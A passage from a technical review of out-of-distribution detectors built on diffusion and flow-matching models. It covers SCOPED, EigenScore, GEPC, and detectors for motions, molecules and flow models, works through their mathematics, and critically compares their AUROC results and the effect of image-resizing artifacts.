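To score an image, SCOPED adds noise, runs the network once to get the score, and then estimates the curvature. An exact trace would need a separate derivative for each of the thousands of pixel values. Hutchinson's method avoids this with a random vector $v$, for example one whose entries are $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. For any matrix $A$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[v^\top A v\big] = \sum_{i,j}A_{ij}\,\mathbb{E}[v_iv_j] = \sum_i A_{ii},$$

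because $v_iv_j$ averages zero when $i$ and $j$ differ and equals 1 when they are the same. Here $A$ is the matrix of derivatives of the score. Deep-learning software can compute $Av$ directly, without building $A$, in an operation called a Jacobian-vector product. It costs about as much as one model evaluation. A single random vector leaves an error from the off-diagonal entries, which describe how changing one pixel affects the score at another. More vectors would reduce this error, but Barkley and colleagues consider one often sufficient.

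They chose two noise levels using only ID images: timestep 1, which is almost clean, and timestep 300, where by their measure about 95% of the signal remains. A Gaussian model shows why the two might give different answers. Suppose the base set has variance $v_i$ in image component $i$, and the test images have variance $u_i$ there. At noise level $\sigma$, the expected ratio is a weighted average of

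$$\frac{u_i+\sigma^2}{v_i+\sigma^2}, \qquad\text{with weights proportional to}\qquad \frac{1}{v_i+\sigma^2}.$$

The ratio therefore compares each component's strength with its usual strength, and fine detail gets the most weight. A detail component of variance 0.0001 counts 5,000 times as much as a shading component of variance 1 when $\sigma=0.01$, but only twice as much when $\sigma=1$.

Barkley and colleagues fit a kernel density estimate to the ID ratios at each of the two timesteps. The novelty score is the larger of the two negative log-densities, so an image needs to look unusual at only one timestep. The flaw in this rule is that a negative log-density depends on how widely the ID values are spread. If the ratios are spread ten times as widely at one timestep, typical ID images get a value about 2.3 higher there, and that timestep will tend to decide the score even when the other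 has clearer evidence.

### SCOPED on images

All the image tests use one network trained on CelebA's faces, so the identity doesn't imply ratios near 1 when another dataset is treated as familiar. The single version uses only timestep 300, and the oracle version uses the one timestep with the best AUROC on each pair. Both of these and the standard version include a sign factor. The last column shows the standard version without it.

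| ID set against OOD set | Single | Standard | Oracle | Standard, no sign factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | 0.774 | 0.814 | 0.964 | 0.850 |
| CIFAR-10 against CelebA | 0.867 | 0.940 | 0.885 | 0.899 |
| CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | 0.460 | 0.477 | 0.768 | 0.863 |
| SVHN against CIFAR-10 | 0.976 | 0.971 | 0.993 | 0.996 |
| SVHN against CelebA | 1.000 | 0.996 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
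| SVHN against CIFAR-100 | 0.966 | 0.959 | 0.975 | 0.997 |
| CelebA against CIFAR-10 | 0.938 | 0.925 | 0.938 | 0.602 |
| CelebA against SVHN | 1.000 | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.987 |
| CelebA against CIFAR-100 | 0.971 | 0.962 | 0.971 | 0.634 |
| Average | 0.884 | 0.892 | 0.944 | 0.870 |

On the same nine pairs, Barkley and colleagues quote averages of 0.918 for DiffPath and 0.928 for MSMA, each with ten model evaluations. Standard SCOPED uses two evaluations and two Jacobian-vector products, which take about as much compute as four evaluations. The single version takes about as much as two. Compared with DiffPath and MSMA, the standard version therefore reduces compute by a factor of 2.5 and the single version by a factor of 5. The order-of-magnitude reduction that Barkley and colleagues claim in their ICLR 2026 abstract holds only against slower methods. SCOPED and MSMA can run their evaluations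 in parallel, but DiffPath cannot.

The second timestep adds only 0.008 to the average. Knowing the best timestep in advance (the oracle) would add another 0.052, but a user can't know it because it depends on the unfamiliar dataset. With CIFAR-10 as the ID set, the best timestep is 200 for SVHN but 1 for CelebA and CIFAR-100. The oracle isn't a true upper limit, since the standard version beats it on CIFAR-10 against CelebA by combining two timesteps.

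Barkley and colleagues describe performance as fairly insensitive to the choice of timestep, which is roughly true of the averages but not of individual dataset pairs. On CIFAR-10 against CelebA, the AUROC is 0.280 at timestep 200 and 0.867 at timestep 300. An AUROC of 0.280 after a density fit means that the faces tend to have more typical ratios than the ID images. It isn't obvious why a gradual change in noise would produce such a reversal, and the paper doesn't explain it.

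### The sign factor

The sign factor is hard to justify from the theory. Barkley and colleagues multiply each ratio by the sign of the sum of the score's components, arguing that the squared norm in the numerator loses the score's orientation while the trace in the denominator keeps it. But reversing the sign convention for the score would reverse every ratio, and a density fit would give the same result. Their factor, however, can differ between images because it records whether the score points towards a brighter or darker image overall. This is new information unrelated to the identity. DiffPath-6D includes something similar in its sums of signed values.

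In the centred Gaussian example, this sign is equally likely to be positive or negative, and the familiar ratios split into two groups near 1 and −1. On real images, removing the sign lowers the AUROC for CelebA against CIFAR-10 from 0.925 to 0.602, but raises it for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 from below chance to 0.863. Barkley and colleagues point out that they chose the noise levels without any OOD images, but their evidence for the sign factor is its effect on average OOD performance. With CIFAR-10 as the ID set, removing the factor improves performance on two of the three pairs.

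### SCOPED on robot control

Barkley and colleagues also tried SCOPED on recordings of simulated robots, where each input lists what a robot sensed, what it did, what it sensed next and what reward it received. They trained a separate diffusion model on recordings from each controller and used a single noise level. The model's training set is the ID set here, so the identity applies. With the model trained on a humanoid robot that had learned to stand, recordings of it standing had ratios close to 1, and recordings of a robot that had learned to walk had higher, more scattered ratios.

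The AUROC was 1.000 in all ten tests on the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated tasks. Four of these tests compared controllers that had learned the same task and differed only in the random seed used in training. This sensitivity is impressive, but it could be a nuisance to an engineer who retrains a controller and does not want an alarm on every step it takes. Barkley and colleagues, who present the tests as sanity checks, included no competing detectors, so the tests may simply have been easy.

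Recordings of untrained, partly trained and expert controllers from D4RL, another collection of simulated robot tasks, were harder to tell apart. SCOPED separated most of them almost perfectly for a hopping robot and a two-legged walker, but did worse on a four-legged robot. Diffusion models trained on the most varied recordings made weaker detectors for the hopper and the walker. Barkley and colleagues suggest this is because those recordings include noisy behaviour that overlaps with the other sets. A related reason, based on the example with two levels of contrast, may be that a model that has learned several kinds of behaviour gives all of them ratios near 1.

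### Uncertainty about the clean image

Shoushtari and colleagues begin by asking how much the clean image behind a noisy image could vary. The posterior covariance matrix measures this variation, and it contains the curvature of the log-density.

Take a noisy image $x_t=x_0+\sigma\varepsilon$. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each possible clean image is

$$p(x_0\mid x_t)\;\propto\; p(x_0)\,e^{-\lVert x_0\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}\,e^{\,x_0\cdot x_t/\sigma^2}.$$

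An ideal denoiser returns the average of these clean images, $D(x_t)=\mathbb{E}[x_0\mid x_t]$. Only the last factor depends on $x_t$. When $x_t$ moves slightly, the weight of each clean image therefore changes in proportion to $(x_0-D)/\sigma^2$, and the average moves accordingly:

$$\nabla D(x_t) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[x_0(x_0-D)^\top\mid x_t\big] = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathrm{Cov}(x_0\mid x_t).$$

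The posterior covariance of the clean image given the noisy one is $\sigma^2$ times the denoiser's Jacobian, the matrix of its first derivatives. If small changes in the noisy image greatly change the denoised result, the clean image is uncertain.

The denoiser is also $D(x_t)=x_t+\sigma^2 s(x_t)$. Differentiating this and taking the trace connects EigenScore to SCOPED:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{d}\lambda_k = \sigma^2\big(d-\sigma^2\kappa(x_t)\big).$$

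Here $\lambda_k$ are the eigenvalues of the posterior covariance, which give the variance along each of its main directions. At a fixed noise level, their sum contains the same information as $\kappa$, and high curvature means low uncertainty. EigenScore sums only the few largest eigenvalues.

The two-cluster example shows why this could help. At $\sigma=1$, the posterior variance is 0.5 at a cluster centre and 6.75 at the midpoint, where the clean value could belong to either cluster. A single noise level is therefore enough to detect the midpoint, even though the score there is zero. If we add 3,071 standard Gaussian coordinates, the sum of the eigenvalues rises only from 1,536 at a cluster centre to about 1,542 at the midpoint, a change that a small error in the network could hide. The largest eigenvalue still rises from 0.5 to 6.75.

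### Finding the largest eigenvalues

EigenScore finds the largest eigenvalues without calculating derivatives. It starts with a few random directions, nudges the noisy image a short distance $c$ each way along each direction $v$, and compares the denoised results:

$$\nabla D\,v \approx \frac{D(x_t+cv)-D(x_t-cv)}{2c}.$$

The result becomes the new direction. Repeating this turns the direction towards the leading eigenvector, because each round stretches the component along that eigenvector the most. After each round, the algorithm makes the directions perpendicular to one another so that they don't all converge on the same eigenvector. When $v$ has length 1, the eigenvalue is $\sigma^2$ times the length of the last result.

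In the example with 3,072 coordinates, a random direction's component outside the leading direction is about 55 times as long as its component along it. Each round shrinks this ratio by a factor of 13.5, so it is about 4 after one round, 0.3 after two and 0.02 after three. Convergence is slower when the leading eigenvalues are closer together.

Each direction requires two model evaluations per round. Shoushtari and colleagues mainly use three eigenvalues and 20 noise draws, which with five timesteps comes to $2\times3\times20\times5=600$ evaluations per round, or 1,800 for three rounds. Using fewer evaluations barely affects detection. Reducing the noise draws to five lowers the average AUROC only from 0.834 to 0.832, and using just the largest eigenvalue raises it to 0.840. EigenScore still requires far more computation than SCOPED or MSMA.

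### Does unfamiliarity increase the model's uncertainty?

EigenScore standardises its eigenvalue sum at each timestep, using the mean and standard deviation for ID images, and adds the results without fitting a density. It treats only unusually high uncertainty as a sign of novelty, so it relies on OOD images to raise the model's uncertainty.

Shoushtari and colleagues support this by comparing statistics. With CIFAR-10 as the ID set, the likelihoods, score norms and path derivatives of CIFAR-100 images largely overlap with those of ID images. SVHN images have lower score norms and derivatives than ID images, so a threshold that flags high values would fail. The eigenvalue sum is higher for the OOD images from both datasets. These results count against a one-sided threshold on a score norm, but less against MSMA and DiffPath, which use density fits.

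They also offer a theoretical argument based on a correct result about denoising errors. If two ideal denoisers process the same images, the one trained on a different distribution can't have a lower average error than the one trained on the images' own distribution. But a detector applies one denoiser to two sets of images, and the result doesn't imply that a CIFAR-10 denoiser makes larger errors on SVHN than on CIFAR-10. In the earlier Gaussian example, the low-contrast images were easier to denoise than the ID images.

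The model's uncertainty can also differ from its actual error, because the posterior covariance gives the error expected if the image came from the training distribution. In the Gaussian example, this covariance is $\sigma^2/(1+\sigma^2)$ in every direction for every input, including the all-grey image, so EigenScore would perform at chance. In theory, then, uncertainty can be higher on OOD images, as it is at the midpoint between two clusters, but it doesn't have to be.

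As the noise grows, the posterior covariance approaches the covariance of the clean training images, because extreme noise removes all information about the clean image. In the Gaussian example, its eigenvalues approach 1. Shoushtari and colleagues mistakenly conclude in a lemma that every eigenvalue approaches $\sigma^2$. They are still right that the covariance can't reveal an unfamiliar input at high noise, since it is nearly the same for every input. They also measured the largest eigenvalue becoming less useful as the noise increases.

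### EigenScore on far-OOD images

Shoushtari and colleagues trained a separate diffusion model on each ID set and tested each ID/OOD pair on 500 images from each set. For the main results, they chose the timesteps and the method of averaging noise draws separately for each pair, using another 500 OOD images that someone deploying a detector wouldn't have. A second set of results uses the same five timesteps throughout. The last column is DDPM-OOD, which compares an image with its restored version.

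| ID set against OOD set | EigenScore, tuned | EigenScore, fixed | DDPM-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA against CIFAR-10 | 0.965 | 0.964 | 0.922 |
| CelebA against SVHN | 0.896 | 0.893 | 0.992 |
| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | 0.825 | 0.778 | 0.944 |
| CIFAR-10 against CelebA | 0.885 | 0.866 | 0.642 |
| CIFAR-100 against SVHN | 0.683 | 0.648 | 0.870 |
| CIFAR-100 against CelebA | 0.700 | 0.448 | 0.496 |
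| SVHN against CIFAR-10 | 0.991 | 0.990 | 0.963 |
| SVHN against CelebA | 0.998 | 0.995 | 0.996 |
| Average of 10 far-OOD pairs | 0.887 | 0.850 | 0.873 |

Tuned EigenScore averages about 0.87 over all 12 pairs, compared with 0.82 for DDPM-OOD, the best competing method, but much of that lead comes from CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. On the far-OOD pairs alone, the lead is only 0.014, and with fixed settings EigenScore falls behind. The abstract of the conference version, *EigenScore* (2026), gives the improvement over the best baseline as up to 2%, down from up to 5% in the preprint, so the final figures may differ from these.

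EigenScore does worse than DDPM-OOD whenever the OOD images come from SVHN. Pictures of house numbers are mostly smooth, and a model's uncertainty can be low on a smooth image even if its training data contained nothing similar. Using more timesteps makes this worse. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the AUROC falls from 0.778 with five timesteps to 0.627 with ten. A density fit that also flagged unusually low uncertainty might help, but it would give up the fixed rule that higher uncertainty means OOD, which Shoushtari and colleagues consider an advantage.

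### Testing the score's symmetry

Two scores of the same length can point in different directions, and Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues (2026), in *GEPC*, look for a way to use this. Suppose that photographs and their mirror images are equally likely. The score of a mirrored photograph should then be the mirror image of the original's score. If $P_g$ applies a transformation such as a flip, the mismatch is

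$$r_g(x_t) = P_g^{-1}s(P_g x_t) - s(x_t).$$

To measure the mismatch, one computes the network's score for a transformed copy of the noisy image, undoes the transformation on that score, and subtracts the score of the untransformed image. The mismatch is zero if the network is ideal and the training distribution is perfectly symmetric.

GEPC uses horizontal and vertical flips, rotations by 90 and 180 degrees, one-pixel shifts along each axis that wrap around the edges, and the unchanged image, which contributes nothing. The detector squares the mismatches, averages them, and divides by the squared size of the score. It repeats this at the few noise levels where the result varies least across ID images, relative to its mean, and then fits a density. Each level takes eight model evaluations. GEPC also produces a map of where the symmetry breaks, since the mismatch has a value at every pixel.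 On radar images of the sea, the maps highlighted ships and their wakes, even though the network was trained on ordinary photographs.

Rouzoumka and colleagues compare Gaussians with different means to show what symmetry adds to score norms. A Gaussian's average squared score norm doesn't depend on its mean $\mu$, but the mismatch when all signs are reversed does. The squared length of this mismatch, averaged over the reversal and the unchanged image, is $2\lVert\mu\rVert^2/\sigma^4$.

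Like DiffPath's theorem, the example gives each distribution its own score, but a detector has only one network. If that network has learned a Gaussian with mean $\mu$, the mismatch under sign reversal is $-2\mu/\sigma^2$ for every input, so it can't separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. Dividing this constant by the squared size of the score would turn GEPC back into a score-norm detector. In practice, the mismatch can vary between images because photographs aren't Gaussian and the network's errors grow on unfamiliar inputs.

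The method also doesn't recover all the directional information that norms discard. The squared mismatch under a horizontal flip is the same for a noisy image and its mirror image, because the calculation compares the same two scores both times. That part of GEPC therefore doesn't solve the earlier problem of telling left-facing from right-facing faces.

With a network trained on CelebA and evaluated 16 times per image, GEPC averages an AUROC of 0.908 on the nine pairs used for SCOPED. This is higher than SCOPED's 0.892 but lower than the averages for DiffPath and MSMA. GEPC's AUROC is at least 0.999 on all five pairs that include CelebA, but averages only 0.793 on the other four, where MSMA averages 0.882. A symmetry test's success on upright faces is surprising, because they look very different upside down. The density fit may be detecting a characteristic amount of asymmetry in faces,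 or traces left by shrinking the CelebA images to 32 × 32 pixels.

GEPC did much worse when Rouzoumka and colleagues retested it for their May 2026 comparison of detectors. Every method used the same networks, which combined two designs with two training sets. GEPC's average over 12 pairs ranged from 0.616 to 0.774, and was 0.022 to 0.176 lower than MSMA's in all four settings. The retest used eight evaluations per image instead of 16 and added a set of textures, which may explain part of the drop. But Rouzoumka and colleagues invented GEPC and had no obvious reason to handicap it. The best detector in their comparison reads activations inside the network rather than the score, and averages between 0.887 and 0.928 with a single evaluation.

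## 2025 and 2026: robot motions, molecules and flow-matching models

On photographs, a detector can succeed by picking up texture or traces of resizing. Motions and molecules have neither, so they test whether the statistics reflect something more general, as SCOPED's results on simulated robots suggested. The statistics also need new definitions for these data, because Gaussian noise can't be added directly to a rotation or an atom type. Flow-matching models generate data much as diffusion models do, but they learn a velocity and train towards straight paths, which changes how to interpret a bend in the path.

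### Motions made of positions and rotations

*DOSE3* (Cheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) adapts DiffPath's six statistics to moving objects. Each input is a sequence of 128 poses, each with a position and an orientation.

Gaussian noise can be added directly to a position but not to an orientation, which is a 3 × 3 rotation matrix. The average of two rotation matrices usually isn't a rotation. For example, if one matrix leaves an object unchanged and the other turns it 180 degrees about the vertical axis, their average flattens the object onto that axis. Cheng and colleagues therefore write each rotation as a vector of three numbers that points along the axis of the turn and has the angle as its length. They scale rotations and draw Gaussian noise in this form, then convert the results to matrices and multiply them.

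Converting a noise prediction to a score is only approximate at high noise, because rotations wrap around. With a standard deviation of one radian per axis, about 2% of noise vectors are longer than half a turn. Each of these gives the same rotation as a shorter turn the other way, so no network can tell which vector produced it.

The detector computes the six statistics separately for each rotation axis and for positions, then fits a density to the resulting 24 numbers. It adds random noise to the motion, whereas DiffPath follows the probability-flow path. The published algorithm appears to draw new noise at each level. If so, the change between two accurate noise predictions mostly reflects the difference between the two draws, and the three statistics based on such changes depend little on path curvature.

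The tests use three datasets. Oxford RobotCar and KITTI contain car journeys, and IROS20 contains the poses of tracked objects. The AUROCs below come from models trained on either KITTI or Oxford. "Axes merged" means the detector pools the three rotation axes.

| ID set against OOD set | KITTI model, positions only | KITTI model, full motion | KITTI model, axes merged | Oxford model, full motion |
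|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford against KITTI | 0.362 | 1.000 | 0.845 | 0.934 |
| KITTI against Oxford | 0.770 | 0.956 | 0.952 | 0.999 |
| Oxford against IROS20 | 0.417 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| IROS20 against Oxford | 0.585 | 0.931 | 0.398 | 0.124 |
| KITTI against IROS20 | 0.793 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| IROS20 against KITTI | 0.409 | 0.897 | 0.234 | 0.433 |

Rotations clearly matter, and so does keeping the axes separate. The number of noise levels matters much less. The KITTI model averages 0.964 with five levels and 0.966 with 30.

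The most informative failure is the Oxford model's 0.124, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to Oxford's journeys being less varied than IROS20's. The density fit could turn that difference into an AUROC below 0.5. Suppose that one statistic averages zero in both sets but has a standard deviation of 10 for the ID set and 1 for the OOD set. The OOD values then sit where the fitted density is highest, and the AUROC is 0.06. Swapping the two sets gives 0.94. The all-grey image showed the same problem, but in the diffusion model instead of the density fit. With 24 statistics, a check for unusually high fitted density might catch some of these inputs.

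Success on motions doesn't prove that the detector recognises a new kind of movement either. Most of the separation between Oxford and KITTI comes from rotation about the $z$ axis. Cheng and colleagues shift each journey to start at the origin and rescale its positions, but they describe no such step for orientations. Low-level differences in absolute heading, recording rate or axis naming could therefore contribute to the separation. For example, if $z$ points upwards in one dataset and forwards in the other, the same left turn appears on different axes.

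### Nineteen statistics for molecules

*Out-of-Distribution Detection in Molecular Complexes via Diffusion Models for Irregular Graphs* (Graber, Armegioiu and colleagues, 2025) studies proteins bound to small molecules, called ligands. Its diffusion model describes the ligand's atoms and the nearby parts of the protein by position and type. Each type is represented as a point on a sphere, so that Gaussian noise can be added to types as well as positions. From a noisy complex, the network predicts clean positions and a probability for each type. The predicted positions and the probability-weighted average of the type points together estimate the clean input, and the score is computed from this estimate.

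They trained the model on 10,510 complexes and held out seven protein families entirely. The detector follows the probability-flow path from a complex to noise and records 19 numbers, of which these are the main ones:

| Statistic | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | The model's density at the complex |
| Tortuosity and efficiency | How far the path strays from a direct route, and the inverse |
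| Mean, maximum and spread of velocity | How strongly the model moves the complex, and how evenly |
| Spikiness | Whether the movement comes in bursts |
| Mean acceleration | How abruptly the velocity changes |
| Lipschitz estimate | Stiffness: how much the velocity differs between nearby states |
| Total flow energy | Velocity multiplied by displacement, added up along the path |
| Coupling terms | How changes in position and type go together |

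Several of these overlap with earlier statistics. On an exact path, displacement is velocity times time, so total energy is the sum of squared speeds, much like DiffPath's rate of change. Acceleration is close to DiffPath's path curvature. Tortuosity and efficiency are inverses of each other, so they contain the same information.

The likelihood alone ranked most held-out families as less familiar than the training data. It failed on the carbonic anhydrases, a family of enzymes whose complexes got higher likelihoods than the training complexes. Their ligands are small, and Graber and colleagues attribute the high likelihoods to the same bias towards simple inputs that is seen with images.

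Likelihoods are also hard to compare between complexes with different numbers of atoms, a problem that doesn't arise among images of equal dimensions. The algorithm returns one total log-density per complex, and each additional atom adds three dimensions. Measuring positions in nanometres instead of ångströms would therefore raise the log-density by 6.9 per atom, which could change which of two complexes ranks higher.

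Graber and colleagues turn the 19 numbers into a novelty score by fitting one density to ID complexes and another to OOD complexes from the held-out family being tested. The score is the logarithm of the ratio between the two densities. **Because the detector is fitted to examples from the family it must detect, its results are not comparable with those of detectors fitted only to ID data.** Graber and colleagues call the whole framework unsupervised, but the detector needs labels, even though the diffusion model doesn't.

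The table compares it with standard anomaly detectors applied to the internal features of GEMS, a network that predicts how tightly a ligand binds. Graber and colleagues trained those detectors only on ID complexes, but report the best of five for each family. CASF2016 is a mixed benchmark that resembles the training data more closely than the held-out families do.

| OOD set | Path statistics, two densities | GEMS features, ID data only |
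|---|---|---|
| HIV proteases | 0.963 | 0.922 |
| Carbonic anhydrases | 0.951 | 0.728 |
| HSP82 chaperones | 0.939 | 0.659 |
| Urokinase-type activators | 0.888 | 0.928 |
| Serine/threonine kinases | 0.842 | 0.804 |
| Estrogen receptors | 0.754 | 0.721 |
| CASF2016 | 0.708 | 0.554 |
| Transporter proteins | 0.639 | 0.919 |

Graber and colleagues take the result on carbonic anhydrases as evidence that path statistics overcome the bias towards simple inputs. But the second density could have learned that a very high likelihood is itself typical of carbonic anhydrases, and the 0.951 is consistent with either explanation. They also drew the ID test complexes from the diffusion model's training data, so some of the separation may arise because the network was trained on those complexes.

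The transporter result is poor for a detector that had examples to learn from. Either the path statistics contain little information about this family, or a few hundred complexes were too few to fit a density in the detector's 15 dimensions.

The likelihood alone gives a cleaner result. Across eight datasets, GEMS made larger errors where the median likelihood was lower, with a correlation of −0.88. This comparison needs no OOD examples, but it excludes the carbonic anhydrases, where the likelihood had failed.

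### Why straight training paths still curve

Flow matching draws a noise vector $\varepsilon$ and a data example $x_1$, and joins them with a straight line:

$$x_t=(1-t)\,\varepsilon+t\,x_1.$$

Time runs from noise at $t=0$ to data at $t=1$. The network $v_\theta(x_t,t)$ learns to predict $x_1-\varepsilon$, the velocity along the line from noise $\varepsilon$ to data $x_1$. Many of these lines cross at each point, so the best prediction is the average velocity of all the lines that pass through it. A path that follows these averages can curve even though every training line is straight, because the average changes direction as the possible destinations narrow down.

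The velocity also contains the score. Rearranging the definitions gives the noise prediction $\varepsilon_\theta=x_t-t\,v_\theta$. Now restore the data to full strength by writing $\bar x=x_t/t$ and $\gamma=(1-t)/t$. The path equation becomes

$$d\bar x=\varepsilon_\theta\,d\gamma,$$

exactly as in DDIM. If the noise is Gaussian and drawn independently of the data, an ideal flow-matching model therefore follows the same paths as an ideal diffusion model, apart from a change of scale.

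That change of scale can make a path look completely different. For data that follow a standard Gaussian, the exact path of an image $x$ is:

| Scale | Position | Appearance |
|---|---|---|
| Full-strength image | $x\sqrt{1+\gamma^2}$ | Straight line outwards |
| Image shrunk as noise grows | $x$ | No movement |
| Flow matching | $x\sqrt{t^2+(1-t)^2}$ | Shrinks to 71% and returns |

The tortuosity is 1 in the first row, undefined in the second and infinite in the third, although all three rows describe the same model. So a detector's "curvature" depends partly on the chosen scale, and values from different kinds of model can't be compared directly.

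*Native Extrapolation Awareness in Flow-Based Conditional Generation* argues that DiffPath can't work with flow matching because the straight training paths erase the signals it needs. The equation above shows that this isn't true in general. The argument is stronger for the paper's own task, where the model receives a condition, such as today's weather, and generates an output, such as the weather six hours later. There, the possible OOD input is the condition, and the model doesn't map the condition to noise.

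If the condition $c$ fully determines the output $m(c)$, the ideal velocity is $(m(c)-x_t)/(1-t)$, which leads from any noise vector to $m(c)$ in a straight line at constant speed. An invalid condition changes the endpoint, but the path is still straight. A short weather forecast is close to this case, and a standard flow's departure from a straight line has an AUROC of only 0.599 there.

### Teaching a flow to bend

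The paper's method, Diverging Flows, creates the missing signal during training. For each valid condition $c$, it searches for a small change that makes the network's velocity as wrong as possible, and treats the altered condition $\tilde c$ as invalid. With $u=x_1-\varepsilon$ as the straight-line velocity, it adds the penalty

$$\max\big(0,\ \lVert u-v_\theta(x_t,c)\rVert-\lVert u-v_\theta(x_t,\tilde c)\rVert+m\big).$$

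The penalty disappears once the velocity for the altered condition is worse than the one for the valid condition by a margin $m$. A similar term compares directions. At test time, the novelty score sums the distances between the generated path and a point that travels between the same endpoints at constant speed, so it responds to changes in speed as well as bends.

A theorem in the paper shows that any departure from constant velocity requires acceleration. If $\bar v$ is the average velocity over the path, then

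$$\int_0^1\left\lVert\frac{dv}{dt}\right\rVert^2dt\ \ge\ \pi^2\int_0^1\lVert v-\bar v\rVert^2\,dt.$$

This is true of every smooth path, but it doesn't guarantee that an unfamiliar condition will cause a departure. Whether it does depends on how well the training generalises.

The weather test uses 64 × 64 maps of surface temperature from ERA5, a record of past weather. The OOD maps are real ones with artificial hotspots added in cold regions. A second test turns MNIST digits into SVHN-style house numbers, with clothing from FashionMNIST or Japanese characters from KMNIST as invalid conditions. The comparison with DiffPath gives these AUROCs:

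| ID set against OOD set | DiffPath-1D | DiffPath-6D | Diverging Flows |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERA5 against ERA5 with hotspots | 0.973 | 0.993 | 0.991 |
| MNIST against FashionMNIST | 0.981 | 0.991 | 0.955 |
| MNIST against KMNIST | 0.863 | 0.929 | 0.860 |

DiffPath had its own diffusion models of the conditions, so it could examine them directly. Its weather result extends the method beyond photographs, but a hotspot is still a local change in intensity on a grid, which a method could detect without modeling any physics.

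Diverging Flows does not need a second model, and its forecasts are almost as accurate as a standard flow's. However, it needs suitable invalid examples. Replacing the adversarial changes with ordinary image transformations raises the two MNIST results to 0.987 and 0.892 but lowers the weather result to 0.733. Allowing adversarial changes that are too large lowers the weather AUROC to 0.640. A user without OOD examples would have trouble recognising a bad choice of invalid examples or settings.

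### Velocity errors as denoising errors

In *Flow Mismatching*, Chen, Moradi and colleagues (2026) measure velocity errors directly, without changing the training. They mix a test image $y$ with known noise $\varepsilon$ to get $x_t=(1-t)\varepsilon+ty$, then compare the velocity the network predicts with the correct value, $y-\varepsilon$. They square the difference at every pixel and multiply it by $t^2$.

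This is a familiar quantity in a new form. Since $\varepsilon_\theta=x_t-t\,v_\theta$ and $\varepsilon=x_t-t(y-\varepsilon)$, subtracting gives

$$t^2\lVert v_\theta-(y-\varepsilon)\rVert^2=\lVert\varepsilon_\theta-\varepsilon\rVert^2.$$

Chen and colleagues note that the weighted velocity error is the squared denoising error from the likelihood bound. Their detector combines the errors differently. It takes ten evenly spaced times and ten noise draws, keeps the smallest error over the draws at each pixel, and averages over the times. The bound would give the earliest and latest of these times about triple the weight of the middle ones. The image's novelty score is the largest value on the detector's averaged error map plus the average of the map's top 1% of pixels.

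Their theory splits the expected error into two parts. The first is the uncertainty that would remain with an ideal model of the test images, and the second grows with the difference between the test and training scores. The second part is never negative, but the first can be smaller for OOD images than for ID images, so a score difference doesn't ensure a high novelty score. For the low-contrast images in the earlier example, with noise and image mixed equally, the two parts are 0.2 and 0.1125 per pixel value. Their sum is 0.3125, compared with 0.5 for the ID images.

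The method suits factory inspection, where a defect adds something unexpected to one part of an otherwise normal image. Chen and colleagues trained on flawless products and reached image-level AUROCs of 0.980 on VisA and 0.987 on MVTec-AD, another collection of product photographs. On MVTec-AD, restoring the image with a flow and measuring the difference reached 0.966, and the best other flow-matching detector reached 0.952. The gain over restoration is evidence for comparing velocities directly, since both methods used the same type of network and training. However, the model also receives the product's category by default, and both datasets contain only photographs.

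### Carrying the statistics to new data

Denoising errors keep the same definition in flow matching, apart from a factor of $t^2$. Score norms and DiffPath's two statistics can also be used once the user converts velocities to noise predictions and matches the values of $\gamma$. This conversion requires noise drawn independently of the data. Some flow-matching methods instead pair each example with nearby noise to make the paths straighter, so their velocities do not determine the score in this way. Straightness, speed and tortuosity must be redefined for each scale.

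Data of varying size need a correction even with an ordinary diffusion model. A squared score norm sums over every coordinate, so doubling the number of atoms roughly doubles it. Dividing by the number of coordinates removes most of this effect. SCOPED's ratio already includes this correction, because its squared score norm and log-density curvature both grow with the number of coordinates. The ratio also stays the same if every coordinate is converted from one unit to another.

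Neither correction specifies how to combine different kinds of coordinates. Rotations in radians and positions in metres have no common unit, and rescaling one changes its share of the total. Cheng and colleagues keep separate statistics for each kind, so the density fit determines the weighting.

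## 2024 to 2026: do the statistics detect new content or new texture?

Image collections differ in processing as well as content. CIFAR-10 images are 32 × 32 pixels, while CelebA and Textures contain much larger photographs, so a detector with a fixed input size can't compare them without resizing. If resizing leaves different traces in two collections, a detector can tell them apart without responding to faces, animals or any other content. Heng and colleagues checked DiffPath for this problem and found that it had inflated many of their best results.

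### How resizing inflates the results

DiffPath's ImageNet model takes images of 64 × 64 pixels, so the simplest procedure is to enlarge CIFAR-10 images and shrink CelebA photographs to that size. Enlarging blurs an image because it interpolates new pixels from the old ones, while shrinking leaves the image sharp. The detector can then separate the two sets by sharpness alone.

A rough calculation shows how strong this cue could be. A colour image of 64 × 64 pixels has 12,288 values, but one enlarged from 32 × 32 pixels by linear interpolation depends on only 3,072, so in suitable coordinates its other 9,216 components are zero. Suppose that in the base set these components are independent Gaussians with standard deviation $s$. Then, at the point on the exact path where the relative noise $\gamma$ equals $s$, they add about 4,608, give or take 68, to the squared length of the noise prediction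 for a sharp image and nothing for an enlarged one. Fine detail in photographs is neither independent nor equally strong everywhere, but even a much smaller gap would be easy to detect.

Heng and colleagues' remedy is to shrink the larger images to the size of the smaller ones first, then enlarge both sets together, so that both have the same blur. These are the AUROCs for DiffPath-6D with the ImageNet model:

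| ID set against OOD set | Uneven resizing | Matched resizing |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 against CelebA | 0.999 | 0.502 |
| CIFAR-10 against Textures | 0.999 | 0.841 |
| CelebA against CIFAR-10 | 0.998 | 0.807 |
| CelebA against CIFAR-100 | 0.998 | 0.843 |
| SVHN against CelebA | 1.000 | 0.964 |
| CelebA against SVHN | 1.000 | 0.981 |
| Average of all 12 pairs | 0.942 | 0.850 |

The four pairs drawn from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN don't change, because all three sets come at 32 × 32 pixels.

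With matched resizing, DiffPath-6D performs at chance when CIFAR-10 is the ID set and faces are the OOD inputs, even though a face is still recognisable at that size and CIFAR-10 contains only animals and vehicles. It does better when the two sets are swapped, probably because faces resemble one another closely, so many CIFAR-10 images fall outside their narrow range of values.

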